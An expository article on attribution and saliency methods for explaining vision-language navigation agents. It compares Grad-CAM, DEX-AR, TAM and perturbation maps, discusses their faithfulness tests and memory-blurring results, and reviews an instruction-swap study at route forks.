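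A map at the language model's input therefore has 8 by 8 cells for the current image and 2 by 2 for an image from ten steps ago. An image from 70 steps ago gets a single value, which it may share with neighbouring images. The encoder's 256 tokens give a finer grid, but the analyst has to save them during the run because the agent keeps only the compressed tokens.

The compression also affects the comparison of past and present images. After 100 steps, the current image has 64 tokens and the past images have up to 291 in total. If every token had the same attribution, summing over tokens would make the past images appear up to 4.5 times as important as the current one, while averaging would make them appear equally important.

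For an agent that writes its actions, the analyst also has to choose which tokens to include in the target score. "Turn right 30 degrees" consists of several tokens, and the model predicts each from the ones before it. Averaging the log-probabilities of all the tokens gives one target for the whole command, but it mixes several decisions. "Right" sets the direction and "30" sets the angle, while "degrees" is almost certain to follow and adds almost nothing. To find out why the agent turned right instead of left, the analyst can use the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left", taken just after "turn", as the target.

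*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) combines the maps for several output words. It compares how strongly each word's score responds to attention on the image and to attention on the text, and gives the word no weight if the text dominates. This works well for captions, where it removes words such as "the". In navigation, it could remove the most interesting cases, because a turn that follows mainly from the instruction would get no weight.

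### Masking the highlighted region

Yao, Ding and colleagues, in *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (October 2026), compared Grad-CAM with three other methods on language-guided agents. Their test of faithfulness masks the region that a map highlights, runs the policy again and measures how far the log-probability of the chosen action falls. Since masking any part of an image can disturb a policy, they subtract the average fall from $R$ random masks:

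$$\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \Delta_{\text{highlighted}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_{\text{random},r}, \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{q_{\text{clean}}(a)}{q_{\text{masked}}(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy chose with the clean image, and $q(a)$ is the probability of that action. For example, suppose the probability of LEFT is 0.60 with the clean image, 0.45 with each random mask and 0.30 with the highlighted region masked. The log probability falls by 0.29 with a random mask and by 0.69 with the highlighted region masked, so the corrected score is about 0.41. The clean probability cancels, so the score is $\ln(0.45/0.30)$. It is zero if masking the highlighted region lowers the probability as much as masking a random one.

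The second measure is overlap with relevant objects, which the paper calls precision. A separate image-and-text model, CLIP, rates how closely each category of object in the scene matches the instruction. A map scores highly if the area it highlights contains objects with high ratings.

The main comparison uses NaVILA on R2R and RxR, two collections of written directions through scanned buildings. Yao and colleagues multiply both scores by 100.

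| Method | Faithfulness, R2R | Overlap, R2R | Faithfulness, RxR | Overlap, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 9.12 | 21.13 | 7.04 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 7.13 | 23.32 | 6.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 35.91 | 27.83 | 28.62 |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 43.70 | 28.46 | 42.41 |

Grad-CAM did better on every measure than DEX-AR and TAM (the token activation map of Li and colleagues), although those two were designed for language models. If the logarithms are natural, Grad-CAM's score of 17.66 means that masking the region it highlighted typically left the action's probability 16 percent lower than a random mask did. For the new method, the figure is 27 percent. On RxR, however, Grad-CAM and the new method are almost equally faithful, at about 24 and 25 percent.

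Yao and colleagues don't state how large the masks were, what filled them, how many random masks they used or how they adapted Grad-CAM. The shape of the masks could matter as much as their size. A compact mask can hide a doorway that would still be recognisable if the same number of patches were scattered. If the random masks were scattered and the highlighted regions compact, the correction would be too small. Moving the highlighted shape to random positions would be a fairer control.

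Their own method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, for every pair of an instruction word and an image patch, in the current image and each past one. It then estimates which part of the instruction each image belongs to. For an image $t$, this is the average position of the words linked to it, from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1}{L-1}\, p_t(i)$$

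where $L$ is the number of instruction tokens and $p_t(i)$ is token $i$'s share of the image's attribution. Past images with a position close to the current one get more weight. Suppose the instruction is to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television. If the current image has position 0.85, an earlier view of the television 0.9 and a view of the pool table 0.3, the two earlier images get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The method uses these weights to strengthen the words that the past images support, and redraws the current map accordingly.

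This step builds an expectation into the map. If the policy wrongly relied on the pool table when it stopped, an analyst would want to know, but the method would dim the evidence. The effect is limited because the chosen setting keeps at least 70 percent of each original value.

Yao and colleagues argue that existing maps change too little as an agent moves from one part of an instruction to the next. They report that TAM's maps from different stages were 96.8 percent similar, compared with 57.4 percent for their own method, but they give no such figure for Grad-CAM. Low similarity does not by itself make a method better, since maps of random noise could be even less alike.

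### Matching human expectations and being faithful

A map matches human expectations if it highlights what a person would consider relevant, and it is faithful if it highlights what the policy used. Results from Yao and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. On R2R, Grad-CAM's overlap was about four times that of DEX-AR, but its faithfulness was only 3 points higher. On RxR, the new method beat Grad-CAM by almost 14 points in overlap but by less than 1 point in faithfulness. In a test of the method's components, a filter that removes isolated bright patches raised faithfulness from 26.61 to 30.82, while overlap rose only from 41.80 to 41.93.

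The overlap measure can also mislead. It rates objects against the whole instruction, so a map that stays on the pool table after the robot has passed it still gets credit. Highlighting a chair in the robot's way earns little credit if the instruction doesn't mention the chair, even if it made the robot turn. Yao and colleagues combine overlap and faithfulness into a single score, but the two measure different things, and the combined score doesn't show which one improved.

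Li and colleagues defend using human expectations for language models. They argue that masking part of an image changes the text the model writes, so the word under study may disappear and the model's confidence in it before and after masking can't be compared. This is a problem when a model freely describes a photograph, but it is less serious for a navigation agent, because the analyst can hold the chosen action fixed and calculate its probability with the masked image, as Yao and colleagues did.

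Overlap is more useful for judging a policy than for judging a map. If masking tests have shown that a map is faithful and it highlights wallpaper, this suggests that the policy has learned to rely on irrelevant features. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to robot arms by measuring what share of the regions that influenced the action lay on irrelevant background. They report that this share predicted how well a policy performed in new situations.

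To find those regions, they blurred random parts of the image many times and recorded how much the predicted action changed. A region's score is the average change when it was blurred. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (September 2026), Makowski, Gode and colleagues applied this perturbation score to four navigation policies and compared it with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input. At 200 decision points, they marked by hand the image regions that mattered for the next action. The table gives the share of each map's brightest pixels that lay inside the marked regions.

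| Policy | Perturbation, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Perturbation, top 50% | Integrated gradients, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The perturbation maps match the human markings better at their brightest points, except for NaVILA, where the two methods are nearly equal. The advantage disappears over the brighter half of the image. Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients fade as they pass back through the network's many layers, which makes the maps diffuse. They may be right, but agreement with human markings doesn't establish which map is more faithful. The two methods also explain different things, since one measures a change in the robot's path and the other a change in the log-probability of the generated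 text. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

The study also helps explain TAM's low scores in Yao and colleagues' table. Makowski and colleagues found that TAM located objects well for words such as "stairs" but gave diffuse maps for "move forward", which doesn't correspond to any single object in the scene.

### Fixed positions and whole runs

Makowski and colleagues also used blurring to measure how much past images matter. They placed each policy at positions along the correct route, blurred a share of its stored images, starting with the oldest, and recorded how much the next actions changed. For most of the policies, the effect tended to grow as the route went on and the memory filled with more varied images. AwareVLN's actions were less sensitive to the blurring than NaVILA's. AwareVLN writes out its reasoning about its progress, and the researchers suggest that this text may make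 up for the blurred images.

They then let the policies complete whole episodes with blurred memories. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | No blurring | 50% of memory | 70% of memory | 90% of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 55.97 | 50.00 | 47.76 | 35.82 |
| DualVLN | 48.51 | 44.03 | 30.60 | 21.64 |
| AwareVLN | 58.21 | 49.25 | 32.84 | 15.67 |
| NaVILA | 50.00 | 48.51 | 32.84 | 14.18 |

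The percentages are consistent with a set of 134 episodes, so one episode is worth about 0.75 points and differences of a few points mean little. The falls at 90 percent are much larger. AwareVLN lost 42.5 points, more than any other policy, despite its low sensitivity at fixed positions. CorrectNav lost only 20 points, although its actions had changed substantially at fixed positions.

The sensitivities of AwareVLN and CorrectNav are not directly comparable, because CorrectNav plans more steps at a time and the researchers scaled each policy's scores separately. Comparing AwareVLN with NaVILA is safer, since they plan over similar distances. AwareVLN was less sensitive than NaVILA, but both kept only a little over a quarter of their original success rate.

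A fixed-position test puts the agent back on the correct route before every measurement, so mistakes don't accumulate. In an invented example, blurring changes 3 percent of one policy's decisions, and each change ruins the episode. If an episode has 40 decisions, only 30 percent of this policy's episodes are not ruined. A second policy changes 10 percent of its decisions but recovers from 19 out of 20 of them, so 82 percent of its episodes are not ruined. The second policy is more than three times as sensitive to blurring at any one position, even though blurring ruins far fewer of its episodes.

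Grad-CAM importance curves are also measured at fixed positions, because each gradient describes one decision with everything before it held constant. Low values for past images therefore don't show that the agent could succeed without them. Conversely, CorrectNav's success with a blurred memory doesn't show that past images had no influence on its actions.

### Changing the instruction at a fork

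A saliency map of the image does not show how the instruction affects the agent's actions, so the instruction needs its own tests. Makowski and colleagues deleted groups of one, three or five words from the instruction at 100 decision points. In 48 percent of cases, no deletion changed AwareVLN's planned path, compared with 3 percent for NaVILA. AwareVLN may have inferred the missing words from the rest of the sentence. When a deletion does change the path, it is unclear whether the policy responded to the meaning of the missing words or only to the broken sentence.

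Sun, Xing and colleagues, in *NAVBIND* (October 2026), avoided this problem by replacing one valid instruction with another. They looked for pairs of routes that share a stretch and then separate at a fork. The agent arrives at the fork with a fixed history of images and actions, then receives either the original instruction or one with the same beginning and the other route's ending. Both branches are passable, and their correct actions differ within the next four steps, so a policy that follows the instruction has to act differently under the two instructions. They built 3,252 such cases and tested four policies.

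The table lists each policy's published success rate on RxR and how it responded to the change of instruction. The gain in probability is how many times as likely a branch's correct actions became, averaged per token, when the instruction asked for that branch instead of the other. The last two columns give the overlap between the regions highlighted under the two instructions, where 1 means identical.

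| Policy | Success rate (%) | Same actions (%) | Gain in probability | Overlap of gradient maps | Overlap of attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 85.79 | 1.01 times | 0.454 | 0.860 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 32.41 | 2.31 times | 0.420 | 0.602 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 30.75 | 1.44 times | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| FutureNav | 54.5 | 25.49 | 1.55 times | 0.786 | 0.728 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but hardly responded to the change. It produced the same four actions in 85.79 percent of cases, even though it chooses them with some randomness. The matching instruction made the correct actions only about 1 percent more likely. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the joined instructions may read unnaturally, but the other three policies received the same instructions and usually changed their actions.

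Yet Uni-NaVid's gradient maps changed a lot. Each map highlights a quarter of the image tokens, and an overlap of 0.454 means that the two maps share only about 62 percent of their highlighted tokens. Someone who saw only the maps might conclude that the instruction had changed which parts of the image the policy used.

A low overlap between the maps for two instructions does not show that the policy uses the instruction, because Sun and colleagues changed both the instruction and the action being explained. Each gradient map explains the correct actions for its instruction, so one map might explain LEFT and the other FORWARD, whatever the policy did. Maps for two different actions can differ even with the same image and instruction, so a policy that ignored the instruction could still produce a low overlap.

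For the attention maps, Sun and colleagues kept the actions the same under both instructions, and Uni-NaVid's overlap was 0.860. This fits the small change in its behaviour better, but attention weights without gradients are a different measure and don't show what influenced the action. The researchers caution that the overlaps show only how far the highlighted regions moved, not whether these regions are relevant to the chosen branch or cause the action.

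Separating the two changes would take little extra work, because the researchers already calculated the probability of both sets of actions under both instructions. They compared gradient maps for only two of these four combinations. With all four maps, an analyst could change only the instruction, then only the explained actions. If Uni-NaVid's maps stayed almost the same in the first comparison and changed in the second, the low overlap would come from the choice of target score and not from the instruction.
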